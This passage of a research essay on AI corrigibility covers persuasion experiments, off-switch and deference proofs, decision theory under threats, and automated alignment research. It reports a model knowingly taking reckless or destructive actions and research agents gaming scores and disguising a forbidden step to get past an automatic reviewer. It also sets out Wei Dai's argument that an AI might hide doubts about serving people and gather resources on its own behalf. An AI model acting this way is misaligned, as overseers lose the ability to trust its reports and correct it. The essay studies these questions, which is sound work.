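The human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. Many later received coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

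| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AIs were more persuasive than world champions, which is remarkable, but they were far from able to convince anyone of anything. They shifted agreement by about 13 points out of 100. After talking to an AI, 48% of the participants who had opposed a proposal supported it, and about half did not change sides. The different groups of humans won over 24–34%.

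The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect among those who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount of information it provided. It wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers made it write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Limiting an AI's speed and message length would therefore reduce its influence without requiring any knowledge of values, although the AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater.

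These findings weaken Armstrong's premise for current models, but they don't refute it for the far more capable machines he had in mind. They also come from single conversations between strangers about policies, and an assistant that talks to the same person every day might influence her more. Even a temporary effect can change an irreversible decision. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and professional canvassers by about 7 pence. The researchers couldn't detect an effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later, but a billionaire who had signed his will in the meantime might not get a chance to change it.

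Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. This is only weak evidence against Christiano's test, because the participants weren't trying to expose a manipulator, but it suggests that a questioner would need help checking the answers.

### A compact core

Yudkowsky has suggested that corrigibility may have a simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values. Suppose aliens who care only about growing enormous crystals build an AI to help them. Because they may have made mistakes, they want it to accept correction, tell them the truth and not try to change their love of crystals. Human designers would want the same of their AI, for the same reasons. If beings with such different values want the same property, perhaps someone can describe it without listing either group's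 values.

The same principle can still require different behaviour. The crystal growers' AI should warn them about a hairline crack, and a human's AI should warn her about a gas leak. To apply the principle, each AI has to learn what matters to its owners. As in the sealed-envelope example, a short rule can refer to people's values without specifying them. A compact core would therefore greatly reduce what designers have to write down, but the AI might still have to learn just as much about people's values.

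In *Corrigibility*, Christiano reports that Yudkowsky would not rely on such a core unless people could formalise and check it themselves. An AI might seem corrigible while it is less intelligent than humans, then behave in extreme ways when it reconsiders the same principle once it is more intelligent. Christiano hoped that AIs would instead learn corrigible reasoning from humans who supervised their reasoning steps, without anyone writing the principle down. He gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can articulate in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems.

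In 2024, the AI safety researcher Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, an approach he called "Corrigibility as Singular Target". An AI that also wants to cure diseases as an end in itself has a reason to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes. Without that second goal, the AI lacks this reason and works on diseases because its owners ask it to.

An AI whose only goal is corrigibility would be just as helpful to owners with terrible aims, so people still have to supply good ones. The definition of corrigibility also matters more under this approach, because if it includes never steering people's values wrongly, Armstrong's problem becomes part of the AI's only goal.

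### Five ranked objectives

Nayebi breaks corrigibility into separate objectives and ranks them, with the task at the bottom:

1. *Deference.* Wait for a human's approval before acting.
2. *Switch access.* Leave the off-switch as usable as it would be if the assistant did nothing.
3. *Truthfulness.* Make only statements that are true of the world and of what the assistant has observed.
4. *Low impact.* Keep the attainable-utility penalty for side effects as small as possible.
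5. *Task.* Do the job well.

The main proof concerns a one-round game in which the assistant and the human may each see only part of the situation. The assistant can disable the off-switch and act, shut itself down, or wait. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. The assistant's total score is a weighted sum of its scores on the five objectives, and the weights have to be far enough apart that a lower-priority objective can never outweigh a higher-priority one.

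For example, suppose the task scores between −1 and 1, and the weights are 50 for deference, 40 for switch access, 30 for truthfulness, 25 for low impact and 1 for the task. Waiting scores 1 for deference and acting scores −1, so waiting gains 2 × 50 = 100 points. Acting can't gain anything on switch access, because waiting leaves the switch alone. It could gain at most 2 × 30 = 60 points for truthfulness, 25 for low impact and 2 for the task, or 87 in total, so the assistant always waits. If the smallest possible low-impact penalty is 0.1, any side effect loses at least 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the task could gain.

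Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, every optimal assistant puts waiting for approval, preserving the off switch, telling the truth and minimising its impact ahead of doing the task well. The result holds whatever information the human and the assistant have, and even if the human sometimes makes mistakes. It also holds for any task with bounded rewards, so the proof doesn't need an account of human values.

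However, Nayebi also proves that a corrigible assistant can still do harm on average. To rule this out, he assumes that shutting down immediately does no harm on average and that the human is *vigilant*. A vigilant human switches the assistant off whenever she should expect its action to be worse than shutdown, given what she has seen and been told. The assistant can do without knowledge of her values only because she uses her own knowledge of them to decide when to switch it off.

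The game also treats her utility as a fixed function of the state of the world, so the assistant can't change what she values and the charity problem can't arise. Nayebi relies on the low-impact objective to block true statements that mislead people towards irreversible outcomes. But a neutral measure of impact can't distinguish a welcome change of mind from an unwelcome one, which is the same difficulty it has with the vase and the sand.

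A further theorem covers several rounds, assistants that build other assistants, and objectives learned with some error. It gives an upper bound on the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible, but its assumptions are very demanding. The safety margin for each of three conditions on the weights must exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ), where γ is again the discount for delay, this time per round, and S is the sum of the first four weights plus the most the task can add. The margin for low impact is always smaller than the fourth weight, and S is more than four times that weight, so the requirement can hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means γ < 1/9. Such an assistant values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now, so it hardly plans ahead.

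The limit on the probability of failure also includes a factor of 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + ..., with one term per round. Over ten rounds, this factor exceeds 387 million. The actual risk could be far lower, but the theorem guarantees little unless the learned objectives are almost perfect. Nayebi calls learning them accurately the core remaining challenge.

### The cost of many objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, gives a mathematical reason to prefer a short list of objectives. In this model, N agents, some human and some AI, exchange messages about M objectives, such as honesty and privacy. They finish when any two of them agree on the expected value of every objective to within a tolerance ε, with high probability. In the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange grows at least in proportion to

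M × N² × log(1/ε)

This holds even if all the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. Going from 5 objectives to 5,000 makes this minimum 1,000 times as large, and doubling the number of agents makes it four times as large.

Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is inherently intractable, but the formula alone doesn't establish this. The work needed to reach agreement grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so it may be manageable even for a long list. It grows exponentially only if the number of objectives does, for example if every state of a very complicated world needs its own objective. The result also describes the worst case, proving that some sets of objectives and starting beliefs require this much work. Human values may have enough structure to make agreement easier.

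The number of objectives is also a poor measure of how much a machine has to know about values. "Never change people's values in ways they would reject on reflection" counts as one objective, but it contains most of Armstrong's problem. Nayebi proves another bound that partly reflects this difference. For a broad class of methods, if the agents start with different beliefs, the amount of communication they need also grows with the number of states that the objective covers. That number is far larger for a billionaire's possible opinions about charity than for an off-switch, which either works or doesn't.

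## Deciding about bargains, threats and simulated minds

An off-switch lets people stop a machine, but they still have to know when to use it. On some decisions, the owners would be no better than the machine at judging what to do. In a 2018 online discussion with Wei Dai and others, Christiano listed seven ways an AI that is sincerely trying to help could make a mistake its owners would regret on reflection.

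1. *A missed trade.* The AI could have struck a bargain with a distant agent that it can't communicate with, which is known as *acausal trade*. The opportunity disappears once the AI becomes too powerful, and the AI doesn't take it in time. The open question is how a rational agent should act when its own choice is evidence about somebody else's.
2. *A missed merger of values.* Two competing AIs could both do better by agreeing to pursue a compromise between their goals, a "values handshake". The AI can't work out how to make a reasonable one, so it cautiously avoids them all and loses out to its competitors. The open question is what makes such a compromise reasonable.
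3. *A bad binding deal.* This AI knows how unsure it is about values handshakes, but it decides that competition justifies the risk. It makes a permanent agreement that its owners eventually recognise as a poor one. The open question is how to act under *moral uncertainty*, when one doesn't know which moral view is correct.
4. *Too much patience.* Perhaps human values imply a duty to develop as fast as possible. The AI overlooks the counterintuitive argument for this and loses half the value of the universe. The open question is whether good things that never come to exist count as a loss.
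5. *Suffering simulations.* The AI doesn't understand consciousness any better than people do. Under pressure from competitors, it runs simulations that turn out to contain a catastrophic amount of suffering. The open question is which physical processes are conscious.
6. *Too much risk.* The AI has to decide how hard to fight for its owners' values, and accepts a risk of extinction that they would consider too high. The open question is how to compare extinction with a future shaped by somebody else's values.
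7. *Surrender to a threat.* Somebody credibly threatens to blow up the world unless the AI hands over resources, and it gives in when it should have refused. The open question is whether to judge a single choice or the policy behind it.

### When a choice is evidence

The missed trade and the threat both depend on decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Its best-known puzzle is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

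*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes the puzzle as a clash between two principles. The dominance principle says to take both boxes, because you get $1,000 more whatever the predictor did. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box get $900,000 on average, and people who take both get $101,000. *Causal decision theory* counts only what a choice causes, so it recommends both boxes. *Evidential decision theory* also counts what the choice reveals about the world, so it recommends one.

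Acausal trade extends the evidential reasoning to agents who never meet. Suppose one AI's owners love music, and a distant AI's owners love gardens. Both groups want more of what they love to exist anywhere in the universe. If the two AIs reason alike, each might make some of what the other's owners love, because its own decision to do so is evidence that the other will too. Neither AI can check whether the other has done so, and causal decision theory recommends making nothing for the other's owners.

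Christiano didn't explain why such an opportunity might disappear. Perhaps the bargain works like insurance, which people have to agree to before they know whose house will burn down. A more powerful AI might be able to calculate that it would give more than it received, and then it would have no reason to take part.

### A threat against the world

Suppose a stranger demands resources worth 10 to the AI's owners and threatens them with damage worth 100 if the AI refuses. The stranger loses 1 by making the threat and would lose another 5 by carrying it out.

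| What happens | Stranger | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| The AI pays | +9 | −10 |
| The AI refuses and the stranger backs down | −1 | 0 |
| The AI refuses and the stranger carries out the threat | −6 | −100 |

Once the stranger has made the threat, paying looks sensible if there is more than a 10% chance that he means it. But making the threat gains a stranger 9 if he expects the AI to pay, and loses him at least 1 if he expects it to refuse. If strangers can predict the AI's policy, an AI that always pays loses 10 to each of them, while one that always refuses loses nothing because nobody threatens it.

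An AI that follows causal decision theory would commit to refusing threats before anyone made one, because the commitment would cause others to leave it alone. The harder case is an AI that hasn't committed and already faces a threat. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a variant of Newcomb's problem with the same structure. Both boxes are transparent, and the predictor has put a million dollars in one only if it predicted that you would take just that box on seeing the money. Once you see the million, even evidential decision theory recommends taking both boxes, because your choice can't tell you anything new about their contents. But people who reason this way hardly ever see the million. *Functional decision theory* recommends choosing as if you were setting the decision rule that the predictor examined. By that reasoning, you should leave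 the $1,000 in the other box, and you should also refuse the threat.

Refusal isn't always the better policy, though. Suppose a fraction r of strangers are fanatics who would make the threat whatever response they expected, and would carry it out if refused. Paying loses 10 per stranger and refusing loses an average of 100r, so refusing is better only if r is below 10%. If the damage is 1,000,000 instead of 100, as it might be when the threat is to blow up the world, r has to be below 1 in 100,000.

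The AI also needs to know what counts as a threat. A supplier who will stop deliveries unless the AI pays more is probably just bargaining, but a stranger who will poison the reservoir unless it pays is making a threat. One could define a threat as harm that someone would have no reason to cause if they didn't expect to be paid, but the AI then has to work out what they would have done otherwise, which is similar to choosing a baseline for side effects.

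The right response to a threat depends on the owners' values only through how bad they consider the payment and the damage. The philosophical part of the problem is larger, but it requires only an answer in decision theory and a definition of a threat, not a general method for settling philosophical questions.

### A million simulated patients

Suppose an AI can test a medicine on a million detailed simulations of patients, each of whom would go through one simulated day of illness. The test would prevent 50,000 days of illness among real people. If p is the probability that the simulated patients are conscious, and a day of their suffering counts as much as a day of anybody else's, the expected value of the test is

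50,000 − 1,000,000 × p

The test is worthwhile only if p is below 5%. In a variation of the example, a competitor will run the test if the AI doesn't, and will use the profits in ways that do the AI's owners harm equivalent to 200,000 days of illness. For simplicity, the competitor's method involves no simulated patients.

| Probability that the patients are conscious | Expected value without a competitor | Expected value with a competitor |
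|---|---|---|
| 1% | +40,000 | +240,000 |
| 5% | 0 | +200,000 |
| 20% | −150,000 | +50,000 |
| 50% | −450,000 | −250,000 |

At 20%, competition turns a test that the AI should reject into one that it should run, even though there is still a one-in-five chance that the test causes a million days of suffering. Christiano's AI is in this position. It has "well-calibrated moral uncertainty", meaning its probabilities are as good as they could be, and it may have taken a reasonable gamble that went wrong. In practice, it is hard to see how anyone could check the calibration, because there is no list of correct answers about consciousness to compare the AI's probabilities with.

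If the AI could find out whether the patients were conscious before deciding, it would run the test only if they weren't, for an expected value of 0.8 × 250,000 = 200,000. Without that information, the expected value is 50,000. The AI should therefore be willing to give up as much as 150,000 days' worth of benefit to learn the answer, but its owners can't tell it because they don't know either.

The formula contains philosophical assumptions besides p. If the simulations are exact copies of one another, it is unclear whether a million of them contain more suffering than one. The simulated patients might be conscious but suffer less intensely than humans. Some people also believe it is wrong to make anyone suffer for a stranger's benefit, however large the benefit. An AI that gives this view a 30% chance of being correct can't simply add it to the sum, because the view provides no way to weigh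 a violated right against a day of illness.

### Are these alignment failures?

Christiano put the list to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who had just written that if developers get alignment right, their moral errors shouldn't automatically cause a catastrophe. Christiano considered none of the seven an alignment problem, since in each case the AI is trying to do the right thing. He argued that people will face these problems whether or not they build an AI, and that the techniques for solving them probably have little to do with the techniques for building an AI that won't kill everyone. An AI may well solve many of them, but it may also settle whether all NP problems have fast solutions, which nobody calls an alignment problem. However, if an AI took control of the world away from people and could then never resolve these questions, he thought that would probably be a failure of alignment.

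Before Bensinger answered, another participant, Zhu, said he had thought of all seven as alignment failures. He expected that an AI trying to do the right thing would make some mistake of this kind by default.

They could agree on every fact about the seven cases and still use the word "alignment" differently. Completeness depends on how much philosophy an AI needs to avoid the mistakes. Each item on Christiano's list requires one or a few philosophical answers, so none is metaphilosophy-complete by itself. But the list was only a sample. An AI that reliably avoided *every* mistake of this kind, including those nobody has thought of, could settle any philosophical question that bears on what to do, because its owners could give it a decision that depended on the answer. Avoiding all such mistakes is therefore metaphilosophy-hard, at least for practical questions.

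Nobody in the discussion was asking for perfect safety, which Christiano pointed out would require a perfect understanding of physics and of every relevant moral fact. A more realistic AI would notice when a decision was too important to make alone, and ask.

### Would asking a person be enough?

Zhu doubted that an AI could tell when to ask. He called an AI *high-impact calibrated* with respect to its operator if, whenever the operator would consider an action high-impact, the AI classifies it as high-impact with a probability of at least 1 − ε, for some small ε. His argument had six steps:

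1. An AI that isn't high-impact calibrated can make catastrophic mistakes.
2. Corrigibility therefore depends on this calibration, because the AI has to know which actions to check with its operator.
3. To become calibrated, the AI has to generalise correctly from examples of high-impact and low-impact actions to situations it has never seen.
4. To generalise reliably, it needs the concepts that the operator uses, and in some sense has to share her tastes.
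5. It can't learn those concepts without knowing how to pursue her values the way she does.
6. If its "brain" starts out very different from hers, it can't model her concepts unless it is significantly smarter than she is.

An AI of roughly human intelligence would therefore be too alien to know when to ask. Zhu thought a far more intelligent one would be untrustworthy for other reasons.

He supported the fourth step with a true story about helping a very awkward friend to find a partner. When the friend ran out of things to say on a date, he read clever replies from slips of paper he had brought. It is easy to tell him to leave the slips at home, but much harder to explain what is wrong with them so that he also avoids the next hundred similar mistakes.

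As defined, high-impact calibration is easy to achieve, because it only limits how many important actions the AI misses. An AI that asks its operator about every action satisfies the definition. It is difficult to keep both missed actions and unnecessary questions low. Suppose an AI takes a million small actions a day, of which its operator would consider ten high-impact. With ε = 1%, it misses one about every ten days. If it also flags one in a thousand of the harmless actions, it asks about 1,000 unnecessary questions a day.

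Christiano rejected the second, fourth and fifth steps. He argued that an AI that fails to recognise a morally important decision is making a mistake but isn't resisting correction. Zhu accepted this and restated the step to say that such an AI might be corrigible but would still be unsafe. Christiano replied to the fourth step that sharing the operator's concepts is only one way to generalise reliably.

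His main answer was that an AI can mostly use "simple arguments about irreversibility and resource consumption" to tell when to consult people. Knowing which binding agreements are good might take incredible sophistication, but an AI would need hardly any to notice that an agreement limiting everything it will ever do is a big deal. He thought the same was true of the rest of his list, except possibly the missed trade. He also accused Zhu of imagining an AI that was brilliant in some ways and implausibly stupid in others, worse than existing systems at predicting what a human would consider potentially catastrophic. Wei Dai didn't find this implausible, because Christiano planned to build a capable AI by combining many small reasoning steps with machine learning, and a weakness in either part could leave the system weak in some area.

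The seven decisions are a fair test of both positions.

| Decision | Would irreversibility or resource use give it away? | What could the owner contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed trade | No, because nothing happens | Very little |
| Missed merger of values | Only if a competitor makes an offer | Which compromises she could live with |
| Bad binding deal | Yes | The same, or a decision to wait |
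| Too much patience | No, because waiting looks safe | Very little, unless she knows the argument |
| Suffering simulations | Probably, if they are large | How cautious to be |
| Too much risk | Yes | How much risk she accepts |
| Surrender to a threat | Yes | A policy, preferably in advance |

Christiano's simple signs work well for the binding deal, the risk of extinction and the threat, which all involve a dramatic action, but badly for mistakes of inaction. He conceded this for the missed trade, but called it more a slow-burning problem than a catastrophe. That seems right for excessive patience too, since people who discover the argument for speed after a century can still speed up. His answer is less convincing for a trade that becomes impossible once the AI passes a certain level of power.

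However, Zhu's remedy wouldn't catch these omissions either. An AI that saw the world exactly as its operator does would also overlook a trade she had never heard of. Zhu acknowledged that people's own ideas of what is high-impact are often wrong. So sharing the operator's way of seeing is more than the AI needs for three of the seven decisions, and not enough for at least two.

The two sides later moved closer to agreement. Zhu agreed that an AI can safely play Go, prove theorems and do a lot of engineering without generalising as a human would, and limited his claim to very general, open-ended tasks. Christiano thought that well-meaning AIs would rarely make subtle but catastrophic mistakes, and asked for examples of such mistakes.

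Consultation requires the AI to notice a decision and also to stop and ask. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Analyses of the model's internal workings indicate that it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. This weakens Christiano's reply for current systems, but not his point that the important cases are easy to recognise.

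The owner may also be the wrong person to ask. If someone making a threat knows that the AI refers every threat to its owner, he only has to predict what she will do, and she may be more likely to give in than the AI. She would do better to choose a policy calmly, well before any threat, and tell the AI to follow it. People would still make the difficult decision and would have time to think about it, but the policy would work only for threats they had anticipated.

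### How language models reason about Newcomb-like problems

If people can't always answer questions on an AI's behalf, it matters how the AI reasons by itself. DTBench, a set of multiple-choice questions mostly by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld, tests how AIs reason about decision theory. According to the research institute Epoch AI, 407 of the questions have objectively correct answers, such as what a given theory recommends in a particular situation. Random guessing scores 40%. Another 130 have no objectively correct answers and ask about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

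*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the first group correctly. The index combines these questions with two other tests, of how closely a model's ratings of philosophical arguments match those of experts and of whether its beliefs and preferences are logically consistent. Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. So models can nearly always work out what each theory recommends, but they are noticeably worse at judging whether an argument is good, which an AI needs to do to choose between the theories.

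Models do have leanings on Newcomb's problem. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* reports an informal check in which the major models all took one box, though with fewer than the thousands of runs per model that the author would have liked. In another informal test, Fable 5 took both boxes by default, but only one when told to ignore the consensus among philosophers. Some of what looks like a model's own position may therefore be deference to philosophers.

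*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) quotes a finding from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7 that more capable models tended to have attitudes "more favorable to EDT" (evidential decision theory). Such scores are only rough measures of a model's attitudes. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example in which an assistant notices that a program will make an AI act more as causal decision theory prescribes, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered "no" all four times, which counts as favoring causal decision theory, but somebody who rejects that theory could easily give the same answer.

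Kundu and colleagues tested how models play the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told nine models how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine became more cooperative as the similarity score rose. They never cooperated at 0%, and always cooperated once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a similarity of 80%, but never above that.

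Even models that accept the evidential reasoning can disagree about how high the similarity score must be before they should cooperate. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Many of the models treated the similarity score as the probability p that both players would make the same choice. If the other player makes the opposite choice the rest of the time, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth p + 5(1 − p), so a model should cooperate when p is above 71%. If the other player simply defects the rest of the time, defecting is always worth 1, and the threshold falls to 33%. Kundu and colleagues found both assumptions in the models' reasoning, the second more often.

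The models' cooperation didn't always depend on good evidence either. Three of them cooperated even when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference. Anybody who claimed to be similar to an AI with these habits could talk it into a bad bargain.

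Training can also change a model's decision theory without anyone intending it. Researchers demonstrated this with Kimi K2.6, one of the six models that had cooperated with similar players. They put copies of it in groups of 16 to play Prisoner's Dilemmas against each other, where cooperating meant giving up 1 point so that the other player gained 2. Each player earns 1 point per game if everyone cooperates and nothing if everyone defects. But if only eight of the 16 cooperate, a cooperator averages (7 × 1 − 8 × 1)/15, or about −0.07 points, against the other 15 players, while a defector averages (8 × 2)/15, or about 1.07. The training reinforced whatever scored above the group's average, so it reinforced defection, even though a group of cooperators earns more than a group of defectors.

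After 70 rounds of this training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct when asked an abstract question about it. On the 130 attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential side to the causal side and two moved the other way. The researchers designed the games to produce this effect efficiently, and they don't know how large it would be in ordinary training. Developers might be able to reverse the effect with further training, but they would first have to decide which theory they want the model to follow.

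## Handing alignment research to AI systems

Alignment research has to work out questions such as which decision theory an AI should follow and which simulations can suffer, and one leading proposal is to have AI systems do a growing share of this research. People would use today's model to help align a slightly more capable successor, then use that successor to help align the next model, handing over more of the work each time. The proposal is safe only if the AI systems do the research well, including any philosophy it involves.

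### What an experiment can check

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers whether AI systems that are honest and don't deliberately sabotage alignment research could still get it badly wrong. It distinguishes *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a photograph contains a bus, even if they can't define what a bus looks like. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically flawed.

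Alignment research contains both kinds:

| Task | How people could check the result | What the check takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Write code for an experiment | Run it | Very little |
| Make a model less sycophantic | Measure it before and after | That the test measures sycophancy |
| Decide whether an honesty test predicts honesty in real use | Watch the model in real use | That people would notice a lie |
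| Estimate the chance that a new model is unsafe | Release it and wait | That they would notice in time |
| Say what a human value is | No accepted method | |

The chance that a model is unsafe is hard to estimate even when all the evidence is sound. Suppose an AI has written ten papers about its successor, each reporting a result that would be half as likely if the successor were secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that the successor has a secret goal and treats the papers as independent will lower that estimate to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the results mean nothing. The chance of a secret goal is then 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or about 5%, fifty times higher.

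Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their mistakes, because a developer who trusts an optimistic estimate could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. By contrast, physicists in the 19th century widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and later experiments and theory corrected them. Bowkis and colleagues also expect an AI's mistakes to be harder to catch than a human's, partly because copies of one model share blind spots. Training also rewards research that looks right to human reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss.

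These tasks need different amounts of philosophy. Whether a model has a secret goal doesn't depend on what people care about, so estimating the chance that it does is values-free, although it takes good judgement about unfamiliar evidence. Saying what a value is requires answering one large philosophical question. Doing *all* the research that alignment in the broad sense requires is metaphilosophy-hard for practical questions, because it includes finding every mistake of the kind Christiano listed.

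### Ten failures with a score

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested AI agents on the part of alignment research whose results are easiest to check. It covered ten failures that benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model, and tried them out. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a search lasted up to 48 hours. The agents could build on each other's results but never saw the test questions and weren't allowed to copy a stronger model's answers.

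The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training closed. An improvement from 60% to 80%, for example, closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

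For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents hadn't known about. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours of searching on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But in a separate test, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

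In another experiment, the agent was slightly less capable than the model it was training, as it would be under the proposal to have each model align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is a strong result for about 2,400 training examples, but the audit did not test for other failures.

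The agents did not have to decide what counted as a failure, because people had already done so in a handful of tests. Chen and colleagues defined sycophancy, for example, as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth. Someone who thought a model should sometimes let a grieving user keep a comforting belief would write a different benchmark, and a different method might score best on it. The right answer therefore depends on values, but the agents needed only the value judgments already built into the tests. Chen and colleagues say their approach does not cover failures that nobody has noticed yet, because without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve.

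The agents cheated in at least 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, they resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, they wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, or disguised a forbidden step to get it past the automatic reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a detected cheat. However, Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision about each suspected case, so it may have missed kinds of cheating it wouldn't recognise in its own work.

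### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a much less clearly defined task. They found two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when a model's new data no longer resembles its old data. Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent the central question of each paper, six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and time on graphics processors. The researchers who had written the two papers then graded the agent's work as if reviewing it for the conference, from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept).

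The agent's paper on personas got a 2 and the other got a 1. The agents had searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early ideas. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up on the ambitious ones within ten hours. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting a change in the data and, when these failed, concluded that no method of that type would work, which the human reviewer called "a huge leap".

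The agents could also ask AI reviewers for feedback, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting either paper. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better researchers. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers would have recognised a good one.

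Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the work, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team doubt that self-improving AI will soon run out of control. However, they repeated one test with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same faults. They plan further tests with stronger models.

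These results bear on whether a model can tell which evidence would settle a question and when a failed experiment is informative. People have to make the same judgments when they estimate whether a new model is safe. The results don't measure how well a model reasons about values, because neither question was philosophical. Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so the contrast between them probably has more to do with the tasks than with the model.

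### Can an aligned AI be a good philosopher?

In December 2025, Wei Dai argued that alignment training might itself make AIs worse at the philosophical part of the research. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A good alignment researcher needs a correct understanding of what values are.
2. This question belongs to *metaethics*, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. Every proposed answer has flawed or inconclusive arguments, so a good researcher should be uncertain.
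3. On some of these answers, an AI shouldn't always serve people. *Moral realism* holds that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them. If so, an AI should presumably follow the moral truth when people depart from it. Another answer is that an agent's real values are those it would hold on reflection, and an AI's might differ from any human's.
4. An AI that considers these answers possible therefore can't be sure that it is right to serve human values.
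5. A sensible person who was this uncertain would gather generally useful resources, avoid doing anything terrible and wait until she knew more. A sensible AI might do the same on its own behalf.
6. Alignment training discourages an AI from reasoning its way to that conclusion, and may therefore suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning.

Wei Dai describes three forms the distortion could take. The AI might become convinced that there are no independent moral truths, since this belief fits best with serving people. It might say it is uncertain about metaethics but never apply that uncertainty to its own values. Or it might conclude that it shouldn't be so sure about serving people, and hide that conclusion. Dai assumes that an AI's philosophical beliefs can influence what it does, and says he is still uncertain how much weight to give the argument.

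The first step is too strong if it covers all alignment research, because the agents that reduced sycophancy didn't need a theory of values. The step is more plausible for a researcher who has to decide what a machine should ultimately aim at.

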